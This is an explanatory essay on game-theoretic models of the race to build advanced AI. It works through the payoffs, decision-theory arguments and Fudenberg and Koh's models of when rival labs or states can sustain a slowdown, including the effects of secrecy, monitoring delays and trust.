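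*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) suggests that competition can cause reckless development even if it harms only the reckless developer. In its model, developers tend to copy whichever strategy does better, and a disaster strikes only a developer that skipped safety. If skipping safety makes development 1.5 times as fast and a large prize is close, developers as a group do better by being safe when the risk of disaster is above 33 percent. But unsafe development still spreads at any risk below 78 percent, because safe developers keep losing the prize to faster ones.

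### What happens when more competitors join?

In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs, because it counts a smaller fraction of the total harm and has more rivals to win the prize from. With two labs, each puts 11 percent of its computing power into capability research. That share rises to 50 percent with three labs and 95 percent, the most the model allows, with four. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four.

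Gan assumes here that adding a lab doesn't in itself make the industry more dangerous if research shares stay the same. If each extra lab does bring its own hazard, labs may race less hard once there are more than three, but the overall danger still rises in all of Gan's calculations, which go up to five labs.

Each new lab in Gan's model also brings its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among more firms. The firms then move resources from safety to speed, so the danger rises without any new investment. Mergers can reduce the danger in some of the cases the paper covers.

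In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams can, as an exception, lower the danger when teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ (how much skill matters relative to risk-taking) at 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. This happens only where skill matters far more than risk-taking, and the danger is already low there.

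Publishing research could have a similar effect to merging the labs. Gan considers an ideal case in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once, so that all of them work from the same frontier. No lab can then get ahead, which removes both the contest and the incentive to impose danger on others. If there are three labs, one working in secret gets the whole benefit of its own speed but adds only a third of the danger that all three would create by speeding up. When the three share a frontier, each lab's research also adds only a third of the speed, so the lab weighs speed against danger in the same proportion as the whole industry would. The labs then slow to the pace of the common rule.

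This differs from the openness that Emery-Xu and colleagues study, in which rivals learn who is ahead but cannot use what the leader knows. It is also far from current practice. A lab that publishes a few months late keeps a head start for those months, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to race again. Foreign rivals can read the findings too. The catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control over AI, so the model also leaves out harm that people could do with published capabilities.

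### The suicide region

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a market is large enough, firms race even though they expect that achieving AGI would leave them worse off. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) reaches a similar result for two states that can each deploy AGI now or wait.

To illustrate Tan's formulas, suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the state that deploys it first, and that deploying AGI costs 10. The AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and otherwise causes a disaster that does 200 worth of damage to each state. The state that deploys first can expect 50 − 100 − 10 = −60. Its rival gets nothing if the AGI is safe and suffers the same disaster if it isn't, so it can expect −100. Each state would rather deploy first than have its rival do so, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

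Making the disaster worse doesn't change this. If the loss from disaster were 2,000, the first state could expect −960 and its rival −1,000, so deploying first would still be better by 40. The expected loss from disaster is the same whichever state deploys first, so it doesn't affect the choice. When the loss is 200, a state deploys to forestall its rival if safe AGI is worth more than 20, but deploying leaves it better off than a world without AGI only if safe AGI is worth more than 220. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. With a loss of 2,000, the region would run from 20 to 2,020.

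Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that does not strike first can expect peace to continue. The damage from a nuclear war then counts only against striking, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

The result depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy anyway, at the same risk. Of the four outcomes, each state therefore compares only leading and being left behind, and never considers mutual restraint. The result doesn't depend on seeing defeat as nearly as bad as disaster. Tan writes of the "certain doom of the follower", but the formulas put the value of losing to a safe AGI at about zero.

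Suppose instead that a state thinks its rival might also wait, in which case both get zero. If a disaster means a loss of 200, waiting is better when the chance that the rival will deploy is below 60 percent. For a loss of 2,000, that threshold rises to 96 percent. The size of the disaster therefore matters a great deal when the rival might hold back. A state that did consider losing as bad as a disaster with a loss of 200 would wait only if the chance were below 30 percent. The dispute over whether China is racing therefore bears directly on Tan's argument.

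A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has another reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its own AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40 percent chance. Deploying first is then better by 60 units if a disaster does 200 units of harm, and by 240 if it does 2,000. The states most worried about catastrophe could therefore be the most eager to deploy. Tan infers that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightened both governments, would not slow the race by itself and might speed it up.

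Tan's remedies change the payoffs. If the state that lost the race received half the benefits of safe AGI, neither state would have a reason to deploy first. Tan also proposes that whoever deploys AGI should put down a deposit beforehand and forfeit it if the system lacks an independent safety certificate. To align the two states' interests, the deposit would have to be twice what the disaster would cost each of them. Tan accepts that this is impossible for a global catastrophe.

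Tan expects voluntary pause agreements to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But an agreement could change what each state expects the other to do. In the example where the disaster is a loss of 2,000, a 5 percent chance that the rival would keep the agreement is enough to make waiting the better choice.

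## How does the choice change with what a developer expects its rival to do?

In most of the calculations so far, a developer that was unsure of its rival used the same probability that the rival would hold back, whether or not the developer held back itself. But a rival may be more likely to hold back if the developer does too, and restraint can then be the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma.

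### Two probabilities instead of one

Let *a* be the probability that the rival restrains if the developer restrains, and *b* the probability that the rival restrains if the developer races. Restraint then yields M with probability *a* and W otherwise, while racing yields B with probability *b* and R otherwise. The developer should restrain when

*a*M + (1 − *a*)W > *b*B + (1 − *b*)R.

With Gan's original payoffs (M = 2.5, B = 3.2, R = 1.0 and W = 0.6), the left side is 0.6 + 1.9*a* and the right side is 1.0 + 2.2*b*. If *a* equals *b*, racing is always better, as before. Restraint is better when *a* is above (0.4 + 2.2*b*)/1.9.

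| Chance that the rival restrains if the developer races (*b*) | Chance needed if the developer restrains (*a*) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21% | 21 points |
| 25% | 50% | 25 points |
| 50% | 79% | 29 points |
| 68% | 100% | 32 points |

How much a developer's restraint raises the chance that its rival holds back matters more than how likely the rival is to hold back overall. A developer should hold back if it sees only a 30 percent chance that its rival will match its restraint but is certain that the rival will race otherwise. It should race if it thinks the rival is 90 percent likely to hold back whatever it does.

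In July 2026, the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a growing consensus among American AI leaders that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no single lab could afford to slow down alone. In terms of the rule, these leaders think *a* is too low, because their rivals would carry on regardless. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that treat a rival's plans as fixed, which amounts to setting *a* equal to *b*.

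The two probabilities can differ because the rival reacts to what it sees, because something has influenced both developers, or because both reason in the same way.

### When the rival can react

In economists' leader-follower models, one player moves first, and the other sees the move and does what is best for itself. The follower's payoffs then determine *a* and *b*. With the payoffs given earlier for each game, the results are:

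| Game | Follower's reply to restraint | Follower's reply to racing | *a* | *b* | Leader's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | race | race | 0 | 0 | race, for 1.0 |
| Stag hunt | restrain | race | 1 | 0 | restrain, for 2.5 |
| Chicken | race | restrain | 0 | 1 | race, for 3.2 |

A rival that sees a developer hold back will do the same only if it prefers to match restraint, as in a stag hunt, or fears retaliation in a later round.

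Economists use a related idea, the conjectural variation, for choices that firms can adjust by small amounts. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) defines it as a seller's belief about how a rival's price will move when the seller changes its own price slightly. An AI lab might likewise guess how much a rival would cut its research if the lab cut its own by 1 percent. *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (2025) calls such a guess consistent if it matches the rival's actual best response. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the only consistent guess about a self-interested rival is that it will race whatever the lab does.

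A rival can also react before a breakout is complete. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, suggest that people cooperate partly because they think the other player might detect a decision to cheat, for instance by sensing their guilt. In an earlier version (2014), if a player abandons cooperation, the other finds out with probability α and stops cooperating too.

If a developer is sure that its rival will hold back unless it is answering a breakout, *a* is 1 and *b* is 1 − α. With Gan's payoffs, restraint is better when α is above 32 percent. The threshold is the same as in the repeated game because the developer again weighs the extra 0.7 from a breakout against the 2.2 it would lose if the rival answered. Secrecy raises *b*. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that breaking out is more tempting when a firm's internal capabilities take longer to become visible.

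Some critics of racing make the stronger claim that it provokes rivals to race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that refrains makes its opponents "substantially less likely to race", for two reasons. One is that racing can convince the rival that it must race to avoid being dominated, or that mutual restraint is impossible. The other is that a state that is not racing can still use deterrence or offers of cooperation to stop its rival.

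The first reason works if the rival is in a stag hunt or something close to it. The second reason is more convincing for cooperation than for deterrence. A racing state can make threats too, but its rival has less reason to believe its offers to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for both points but measure neither effect, and they don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens.

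The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in *The Hopium Wars*, claiming that a Western race "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one. If he is right, *b* is near zero, but holding back is still the better choice only if *a* is above 21 percent. Evidence that racing provokes racing, such as the American response to Sputnik, doesn't show that a rival would respond to restraint by holding back too. In the laboratory race of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), though, people's unsafe choices did depend on how the players had treated each other and on who was behind.

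### When neither choice affects the other

A rival's reaction is an effect of the developer's choice, so every major theory of rational choice takes it into account. The theories differ when two choices tend to match even though neither affects the other. In causal decision theory, one should choose the act with the best expected effects, whereas in evidential decision theory, one should choose the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome, including what it indicates about others.

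Newcomb's problem is the standard example of the disagreement. A person can take a closed box alone, or take both it and a clear box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if it didn't. Taking only the closed box is good news, because it suggests that the million is there. But the choice cannot change what is in the closed box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case.

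Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same. In Lewis's version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take $1,000, and each gets $1 million only if the other leaves the $1,000 behind. The other prisoner's choice takes the place of the prediction. One way to predict what people will do is to see what a replica of them does in the same position, and another person in the same position is a replica of sorts, though perhaps a poor one. (Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, had already described the dilemma as a symmetrical version of Newcomb's problem.)

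To find how good the replica must be, let *q* now stand for the probability that the two choices match, whichever choice the developer makes. Then *a* is *q* and *b* is 1 − *q*, and the rule for restraint becomes

*q*M + (1 − *q*)W > (1 − *q*)B + *q*R.

Collecting the terms in *q* gives a similarity threshold:

*q* > (B − W)/((B − W) + (M − R)).

With Gan's payoffs, this is 2.6/(2.6 + 1.5), or about 63 percent. In Lewis's version it is only 50.05 percent, because the extra $1,000 is tiny compared with the million.

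Two developers that each tossed a coin would match half the time, so a threshold of 63 percent is 13 percentage points above chance. A developer could reach it, for example, by believing there is a 27 percent chance that its rival reasons the same way and will make the same choice, and that otherwise the rival is equally likely to race or hold back.

An evidential reasoner above the threshold holds back. Lewis, as a causal decision theorist, would take the $1,000 however alike the prisoners were, because his choice does not affect the other prisoner's. A causal reasoner in the AI race likewise treats *a* and *b* as equal when the rival cannot react, and so races.

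### Common causes and common reasoning

Two labs' choices might match because the same thing influenced both. Suppose an investment boom makes both boards impatient. If one board holds back, that suggests the boom is milder than it seemed and the other board will hold back too. An evidential reasoner counts this in favour of restraint. A causal reasoner doesn't, because holding back doesn't make the boom milder.

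Evidential reasoning also needs an estimate of how strongly the two players' choices are linked. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) notes that many things might influence both players, from learning decision theory at college to a briefing before the game, and that evidential decision theory can't give an answer without probabilities for these influences.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argues that players' choices can also be linked because they reason alike. His 1983 column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), compares the prisoner's dilemma to an arithmetic problem. Two children who have never met will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. If the dilemma likewise has a single rational answer, all rational players will reach it, so either everyone cooperates or everyone defects. Since everyone does better when all cooperate,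 Hofstadter concludes that cooperation must be the answer. He calls players superrational if they reason this way and expect the others to do so too.

Hofstadter tested the idea on twenty friends. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and the choice counted against all nineteen others. In each pairing, both players got $3 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. Otherwise the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Fourteen defected. Even some of the six cooperators had other reasons: one tossed a coin, and another didn't want to appear in print as a defector. By the formula above, an evidential reasoner in this game would cooperate only if they expected the choices to match more than 71 percent of the time.

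Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) develop a similar idea into a general theory in *Functional Decision Theory*. They argue that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run. In their example, two calculators working out the same sum show the same answer because they compute the same function. If both are also pink, that is only a correlation, so buying a green calculator in Paris would not change the colour of one in Tokyo.

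Suppose two developers know they follow the same procedure. Each gets 2.5 if it leads them to hold back and 1.0 if it leads them to race, so a functional reasoner holds back. In the investment boom, a functional reasoner races, because the boom doesn't depend on how the developer reasons.

| Why the choices match | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival sees the choice and reacts | counts it | counts it | counts it |
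| Something has influenced both | ignores it | counts it, unless the developer already knows the influence | ignores it |
| Both reason in the same way | ignores it | counts it | counts it |

Restraint can be the better choice even when the rivals' decision procedures are not identical. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers two functional reasoners whose decisions are 80 percent correlated. With Gan's payoffs, restraint would then average 2.12 and racing 1.44. A functional reasoner stops cooperating against a causal reasoner, who decides differently.

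Functional decision theory requires working out what would happen if a fixed procedure gave a different answer from the one it gives, which is like working out what would follow if 507 divided by 13 were 49. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this gap in the theory but regard it as a technical problem, since mathematicians reason about unproved claims all the time. It is a bigger problem for companies, because nobody can write down the procedure that a board follows.

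People who favour cooperation often point out that two identical causal reasoners get 1.0 each, while two identical evidential or functional reasoners get 2.5 each. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, replies that this comparison holds only when players are paired with their own kind. When cooperators and defectors are paired at random, the defectors end up richer. In Hofstadter's experiment, the defectors received $43 each and the cooperators $15. Neal would defect even if cooperators tended to meet cooperators, because nobody can choose which group they belong to.

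The philosopher John Leslie (1991) disagreed. He imagines a person with an exact double in the other half of the universe. By throwing a stone, the person ensures that the double throws one too, and Leslie considers this as good as causing the double's throw. Real competitors are not exact doubles. In Gan's game, all three theories recommend racing if the competitors' choices match less than 63 percent of the time.

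### Are real rivals enough alike?

Hofstadter thought that the United States and the Soviet Union had belief systems "so similar as to be nearly interchangeable" but that neither country could see it. This is a problem for his argument, because superrational players must recognise that they resemble each other.

Some AI developers are also ahead of others. Suppose that in Gan's game, the leading country would get 80 percent of the control and the laggard 20 percent if both made the same choice, while a breakout would still give either country everything. The similarity threshold would be 58 percent for the leader and 70 percent for the laggard. If both believed that their choices would match 65 percent of the time, the leader would restrain and the laggard would race, so their choices would not match. Fourny (2017) gives superrationality a formal basis, but only for symmetric games.

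Differences in values and beliefs can have the same effect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that even those who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe. One reply is that rivals only need to be alike in ways that affect the decision. If both countries in the example thought a match was 75 percent likely, both would hold back despite their unequal positions.

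Another objection is that companies and governments decide through committees, which have no single line of reasoning to share. But groups can be more predictable than individuals. Hofstadter gives the example of two counties, one in New Hampshire and one in California, that might produce similar results in election after election just because their voters are similar, without influencing each other.

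A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. If two companies draw their decision-makers from the same pool of people, and the share of that pool favouring restraint is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, two individual decision-makers will make the same choice 67 percent of the time. Two boards of three, each deciding by majority vote, will agree 74 percent of the time, and very large boards will nearly always agree. An American and a Chinese board don't come from the same pool, however, so the argument applies better to companies in the same city. The argument also helps evidential reasoners more than functional ones, because similar voters are closer to a common cause than to a shared procedure.

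A third lab that doesn't reason like the other two can make restraint a worse choice for them. Suppose the two labs' choices match 70 percent of the time, and a restrained lab gets a payoff of only 0.6 if any other lab races. Restraint is then worthwhile only if the third lab is less than 40 percent likely to race. If the third lab is certain to race, the other two should race as well, even if their choices always match.

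Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf invented a game that shows how doubt about others can spread. Twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. A player wins more on average by holding back only if the chance that all nineteen others will do so is above 10 percent. If they decide independently, that requires each to be about 89 percent likely to hold back. Hofstadter would hold back and Wolf would push. A player who sees a reason to waver can assume that the others see it too, so cooperation can also collapse because the players reason alike.

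A further objection is known as the tickle defence. If an impatient board already knows that it feels the pressure of the boom, it learns nothing more from its decision about how strong the boom is, or about the rival. Neal quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed's reply that the two players may share a way of deliberating rather than the same desires. They can't know where their deliberation will lead until it is finished, so the decision is still evidence about the rival. This reply supports evidential reasoning only where the rivals deliberate alike.

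Experience can also weaken the evidence that a developer's own choice provides about its rival's. In Neal's version of the dilemma, a player doesn't know what share of similar people cooperate, and treats its own choice as one more observation. With Gan's payoffs, the effect fades quickly. If a developer has seen one similar developer hold back and one race, holding back itself would raise its estimate of the chance that its rival will do the same from 50 to 67 percent, which is enough to justify restraint. If it had seen two of each, its estimate would rise only to 60 percent, which is not enough.

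*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) suggests estimating links between agents' decisions by observing similar agents who face the same decision. For AI developers, this would require a record of how pairs of rivals behaved, including cases in which one held back. Two labs that have always raced have made the same choice every time, but that doesn't show what either would do if the other stopped. If one lab did follow the other, it may only have been reacting to the other's choice. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a formal treatment of cooperation between similar agents, leaves open how to tell whether their decisions are linked.

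Little has been written that applies these theories to AI companies, and most of it is informal. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, sets functional decision theory aside in a footnote. Researchers have also studied how AI models reason about such dilemmas. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that training the language model Kimi K2.6 on these dilemmas made it 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct.

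The leaders of AI companies seem to reason alike in one respect. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that executives and researchers increasingly saw a race they could not safely slow on their own, and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. But if each leader has concluded that their own company's restraint would change nothing, the similarity is a reason to expect them all to race.

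Acting on that conclusion can make it true. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), which is unrelated to the company Anthropic, calls a belief about how two decisions are linked "self-confirming" if two players who both hold it will act as it predicts. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who both believe they will decide alike will both cooperate. Two who both believe their decisions are independent will both defect, and neither will see any evidence that this belief was wrong.

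## Can rivals slow down together without a binding agreement?

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) gives the usual objection to a voluntary slowdown, that a company pausing alone could lose years of work and its lead without making the world any safer. Gan finds something similar in a model with three labs, where if one lab adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. But labs in that model cannot change their pace once the takeoff begins, whereas real companies can watch each other and respond.

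Two 2026 papers by Fudenberg and Koh examine what such responses can achieve. In *Racing to Ruin* (July), a firm that stops can never restart. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September), firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. The September model is closer to how companies behave, and its results are simpler.

### What slowing down costs

At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety work advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no risk while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the level that safety work can handle, called the safety line. Above that line, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. Pacing means advancing along the line at speed *g*.

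A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 1/2. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1. If both pace, their profits grow at half that rate.

The cost of slowing down depends on whether the rival slows too:

- If both firms slow from racing to pacing, each loses 2 × 0.5 = 1 in profit growth from its own slower progress and regains 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 from its rival's. The net cost is 0.5, or (1 − *g*)(α − β) in general.
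- If only the leader slows, it loses the same 1 and regains nothing. The cost is (1 − *g*)α.

In return, the firms avoid the hazard of racing. This hazard may rise as capability gets further ahead of safety, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the safety line the same value. Comparing this effective hazard with the two costs gives three regions.

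| Effective hazard | In the example | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

These hazards are high. When both firms race, their profits double in about 0.69 units of time. Over that time, a hazard of 0.5 means a 29 percent chance of disaster, and a hazard of 1 means 50 percent. Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs, because pacing then gives up less growth. If *g* were 0.9, the chances of disaster at the two cutoffs would be about 7 and 13 percent.

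Below the lower cutoff, each firm earns more when both race than when both pace, so the firms are not in a prisoner's dilemma. They would turn down an agreement to pace even if a court could enforce it. The case for slowing them down would have to rest on the harm racing does to everyone else.

### Slowing down first

Between the cutoffs, the game resembles a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. If the firms start level, joint pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 to each firm and joint racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.3448, measured in units of a firm's initial rate of profit. Both firms therefore prefer joint pacing to joint racing.

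Now suppose one firm is on the safety line and its rival is 0.1 behind. The leader slows to the pace of safety while the rival races and catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then, the leader's profit stays flat, because its own progress adds as much as its rival's progress takes away.

1. The catch-up period brings the leader 0.1504.
2. If both firms race afterwards, the rest is worth 0.3448, or 0.1892 after discounting. The total is 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 the leader would have got by racing from the start.
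3. If both pace afterwards, the rest is worth 0.4, or 0.2195 after discounting. The total is 0.3699.

A leader that slows down gains 7 percent if its rival also slows down after catching up, and loses 1.5 percent if the rival doesn't. The leader should therefore slow down if it sees more than a 17 percent chance that the rival will do the same.

A bigger lead makes the offer less attractive, because the leader has to let its rival catch up. With these numbers, a leader more than 0.29 ahead would keep racing even if it knew the rival would pace afterwards. At a lead of 0.29, the leader's profit is about 2.4 times its rival's.

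Restraint also becomes harder to start once safety has fallen behind. The firms must then pause until safety catches up, and the systems they have already built remain dangerous during the pause. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the safety line, two evenly matched firms prefer pausing to racing only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time, less than a fifth of the time racing firms take to double their profits.

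Even when pacing is stable, the firms may not settle on it. *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* points out that players who don't know which equilibrium to aim for may not reach any.

### The threat of racing forever

The firms can sustain pacing with the GRIM strategy from repeated games, in which any departure from the safety line triggers a permanent race. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this strategy works if and only if both firms prefer pacing together to racing together at every capability level they would reach.

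A firm that threatens to race forever would carry out the threat out of self-interest, even though doing so would expose it to disaster too. Once one firm races, the other's best reply is to race as well. At a constant hazard of 0.9, each unit of capability a firm gives up reduces its profit growth by 2 units and its accumulated hazard by at most 1.8 units.

In the repeated version of Gan's payoff table, a country that broke out earned 3.2 for one round before its rival retaliated. Here the rival sees the breakout at once and matches it, so the firm that breaks out gets 0.3448, the value of a joint race, instead of the 0.4 it had. Instant observation removes the breakout payoff, B, which creates the temptation in a prisoner's dilemma.

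Two companies that relied on GRIM could start a permanent race over a false alarm. Fudenberg and Koh also describe a milder arrangement in which a firm that falls behind races only until it is level, and a leader that is not too far ahead lets it catch up. When everything is visible, this arrangement sustains pacing at the same hazards as GRIM does.

### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies usually have stronger models internally than on the market. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that new capability becomes visible, earns money and creates risk only after a lag, *L*. A firm that starts racing in secret gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can react, and keeps that lead for as long as the race lasts.

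With a constant hazard of 0.9, the secret breakout is worth 0.345 if the lag is almost zero, 0.377 if it is 0.25 and 0.410 if it is 1. Pacing is worth 0.4, so the longest lag that sustains it is about 0.61. A firm that cheats for that long ends up with profits 36 percent higher than in a level race. The same formula gives the longest lag for other hazards:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
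|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

Secrecy threatens restraint most when the danger is only moderately above the lower cutoff. When two firms start level, racing each other remains an equilibrium at every lag, even when the hazard is above 1. A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival pushes the frontier forward anyway.

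Firms could shorten the lag by revealing their internal progress before release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest giving access to internal models to an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about their pace of progress. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, covering August to October.

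METR designed the exercise to assess the risk from rogue AI agents, and it would do little to stop a company from secretly racing ahead. Companies could withdraw silently before approving any disclosure, and they could redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies' capabilities, but a rival would need to see those comparisons. The report came out on 19 May, two months after the assessment ended. Paid inspection under a treaty would need stronger rights of access.

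### When a firm can stop only once

In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms advance at the same constant speed and choose only when to stop for good. Danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so the danger ends once both firms stop, but their profits continue.

Even with perfect information, the frontier can then advance further than either firm would like. Fudenberg and Koh prove a lower and an upper bound on how far. The frontier advances at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival stayed at its starting point. It advances no further than a firm would take it if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop. Such a firm expects each step forward to win customers from its rival, but the rival wins them back with its own step.

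Real firms don't race past the upper bound, because either can end the race there by stopping. At that point, a firm racing alone would risk more than it stood to gain from further progress, so once it saw its rival stop, it would stop too.

In one of the paper's examples, progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.3 by enlarging its market. When the firms are level, it adds another 0.5 by taking customers from the rival. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of 1.5 with each unit of progress. If the firms could choose a common stopping point, they would ignore the customers they take from each other and stop when the hazard reached 0.3.

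| Stopping point | Hazard | Time | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for both firms | 0.30 | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower bound | 0.43 | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper bound | 0.80 | 3.5 | 78% |

Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which one firm plans to stop first, and with these numbers both firms reach the upper bound.

Two firms that observe each other perfectly can keep to the pace they both prefer in the September model, but they overshoot in the July model, where a firm that stops can never restart. That firm cannot punish a rival that carries on, so stopping early gives the rival a lead. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if stopping were reversible, firms could use threats to sustain an early halt, but they could also use the same threats to sustain races beyond the upper bound.

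The two models also differ in the risk that remains after a firm stops. In the September model, systems that are ahead of safety stay dangerous during a pause. In the July paper's brief treatment of such lasting risk, firms respond to how fast the hazard is growing relative to its level. A severe but steady hazard no longer gives them a reason to stop, because they face it whether or not they stop. A firm that already expects disaster also has less future profit to protect. Adding lasting risk to the example above would remove the upper bound.

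### When news of a stop travels slowly

In the September model, the lag lets one side race ahead before a rival that is holding back finds out. In *Racing to Ruin*, the delay instead means that when a firm stops, a rival that would be willing to stop too doesn't know it yet. Until the rival finds out, the firm that stopped remains exposed to the danger and loses ground.

Fudenberg and Koh calculate this for a constant hazard of 1, which means disaster ends a race after one unit of time on average. With a discount rate of 0.1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, stopping together immediately is worth 10 to each firm, and racing until disaster is worth 1.18. Stopping is worth 0.74 to a firm whose rival never notices.

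If news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time on average to reach the rival, stopping first is worth less than racing, and endless racing becomes an equilibrium. With a 15-unit delay, the rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of noticing the stop before disaster strikes. Stopping is worth so much in this example that even a small chance of the rival stopping too justifies going first. With slower news, a joint stop is still an equilibrium, but neither firm would risk stopping first.

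If firms learn faster that a rival has stopped, the race always ends unless a disaster comes first. Each firm still prefers the other to stop first, because the one that stops second gains a small lead, so both may hold out for a while. Faster news makes that lead smaller and the wait shorter.

### Trust, and why faster monitoring can hurt

All this assumes that each firm knows its rival is rational. Suppose instead that each firm thinks its rival is rational only with probability *p*, and that a rival that isn't rational will never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call a rival that never stops a "crazy type", but a company convinced there was no danger would behave the same way.

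Rational firms can stop in two ways. One firm can stop first and hope its rival notices and follows. Faster monitoring makes this more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. Alternatively, both can stop on a date they each expect, without waiting for proof. Each is then tempted to carry on until it confirms that the other has stopped. Faster monitoring strengthens that temptation, because it shortens the wait for confirmation and so the time at risk.

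These effects produce three zones of trust, whose boundaries depend on how fast news travels. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the same example.

| Average delay before a firm notices a stop | Every equilibrium is an endless race | Both an immediate stop and an endless race are equilibria | Stopping first can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | *p* below 6.9% | 6.9% to 30% | above 30% |
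| 2 | below 8.7% | 8.7% to 17% | above 17% |
| 1 | below 11.1% | none | above 11.1% |
| 0.5 | below 7.9% | none | above 7.9% |
| 0 | below 4.7% | none | above 4.7% |

Suppose two rational firms each think the other is 8 percent likely to be rational. With a monitoring delay of 4, they can stop together. If better monitoring cuts the delay to 2, each would rather wait for proof, so both race until disaster. At a delay of 0.5, each firm would learn that the other had stopped soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile. A partial improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm.

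In the high-trust zone, endless racing between two rational firms becomes unlikely as trust rises. With a delay of 2 and a 50 percent chance that the rival is rational, the probability of endless racing is at most 4.4 percent in any equilibrium.

The trust levels in the table are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. Less patient firms need far more trust. With a discount rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the boundaries at a delay of 2 would rise from 8.7 to 26 percent and from 17 to 72 percent.

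Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, draws on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose to argue that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk each distrust the others with very powerful AI. This distrust is mainly about what a rival would do after winning, so it raises the stakes of the race without lowering *p*. But Cowen adds that each man sincerely believes it would be best for the world if his own company won. A rival who takes that belief seriously has some reason to doubt that the man who holds it would ever stop.

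### Two firms, a known danger and only profit at stake

Both papers assume two firms that run the same risk, know how large it is and care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China, although governments have more than profit to lose.

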